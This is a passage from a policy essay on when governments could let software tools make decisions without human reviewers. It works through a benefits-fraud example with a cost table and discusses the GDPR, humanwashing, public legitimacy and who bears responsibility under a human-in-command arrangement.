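A government could allow an organisation to let a tool decide alone, but only after the organisation shows, on cases with known answers, that its reviewers do not improve on the tool's decisions. The organisation would have to tell each person affected that a tool made the decision and give the reasons. It would also have to offer a review by someone with the power to change the result, and investigate a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenges. If it could not meet these conditions, a person would have to decide.

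The experiments and the bail study provide much of the case for such a rule. People using an AI that outperformed them usually did worse than the AI alone, and most of the bail judges did worse than the risk score. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that better models may therefore lead to poorer joint results. The arithmetic supports this, because reviewers have to choose their overrides more accurately to improve on a better tool. Models have improved greatly since most of the experiments, so there are probably more tasks now on which few reviewers can improve on the tool.

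Removing an ineffective reviewer can also give people more rights, since the GDPR's special rights apply only to solely automated decisions. Wilson and colleagues call language about human involvement "humanwashing" when it makes a system look safer than it is. They note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies another reason to name a human.

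Dropping advance review also frees staff time. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 claims, 100 of them from honest applicants, and reviewing a claim before the decision takes 15 minutes. Suppose also that if the office refuses all 1,000 automatically, half of the honest applicants and a tenth of the fraudsters ask for a review, which takes an hour. Reviewers then pay 60 percent of the honest applicants who ask and 10 percent of the fraudsters who do. The table compares automatic refusal with advance review by reviewer B and by a team that catches 60 percent of wrong flags and wrongly overrides 4 percent of correct ones.

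| | B reviews every flag | Stronger team reviews every flag | Automatic refusal, review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants paid (of 100) | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Fraudsters paid (of 900) | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| Staff time | 250 hours | 250 hours | 140 hours |

Review on request gives the same results as B in 110 fewer hours. If an investigation takes two hours, the office could use the time saved to investigate 55 of the 860 unchallenged refusals, and would expect to find about three honest applicants.

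It does much worse than the stronger team at protecting honest applicants. To match advance review on that measure, the share of wrongly refused people who ask for a review has to be at least

h/s

where h is the share of wrong flags that advance reviewers catch and s is the share of honest people who succeed when they ask. For B this is 0.3/0.6, or half. For the stronger team it is 0.6/0.6, so every honest applicant would have to ask. An office therefore needs to know how good its reviewers are before it can tell whether it would be safe to drop them.

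The field evidence also gives reasons not to permit full automation everywhere. The Dane County judge did better than the tool's recommendations, and most of the fraud accusations that Michigan's program made on its own were wrong. An office that removed its reviewers after testing its tool would have nobody reading the files if a fault like Allegheny County's appeared later. Random checks would probably reveal the fault eventually, but only after the tool had decided many cases.

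Several governments already let organisations fully automate decisions without first showing that their human reviewers add nothing. The UK's 2026 rules permit full automation for most significant decisions, with safeguards, and Canada's directive permits it at the two lowest impact levels. The EU's rules remain stricter, but they don't require this evidence either, and the Commission has proposed loosening them.

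### Legitimacy and responsibility

People may object to a decision made by software even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would. Green's public approval stage could help, because it would let the public choose which decisions software may make alone. A majority might still approve automation that mostly affects a minority, so public approval would not replace individual rights.

Review on request also moves work from the office to the applicant. Crick argues that people can challenge a decision only if they know that AI was involved, understand enough to question its role and have an effective place to bring the challenge. An office could reduce the harm from wrongful refusals by paying people while it reviews their cases, but that would give fraudsters a reason to request reviews. A safer option is to automate only approvals, as the DWP does with unflagged requests for advances,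 and have a person decide on refusals.

Responsibility is a separate difficulty. Crick cites the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that a system's behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. A hurried caseworker who approves every refusal hardly meets that description, so keeping such a caseworker in the process does not solve the problem of responsibility.

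A senior official might meet the requirement better than a caseworker. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that the law should recognise different degrees of human involvement, and uses "human-in-command" for an arrangement in which people make the high-level decisions about how a system works. In a benefits office, one named official could set the threshold, receive the results of the random checks and be required to switch the tool off if errors rose too far. The official would then have the power and information that the caseworker lacked.

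But the official would answer for the error rate, not for any particular refusal, because nobody would have looked at an applicant's file until the applicant complained. That may be acceptable for an advance of a few hundred pounds, which the office can still pay a week later. It is much harder to defend when a court detains someone, because a successful appeal cannot give back the time spent in jail.
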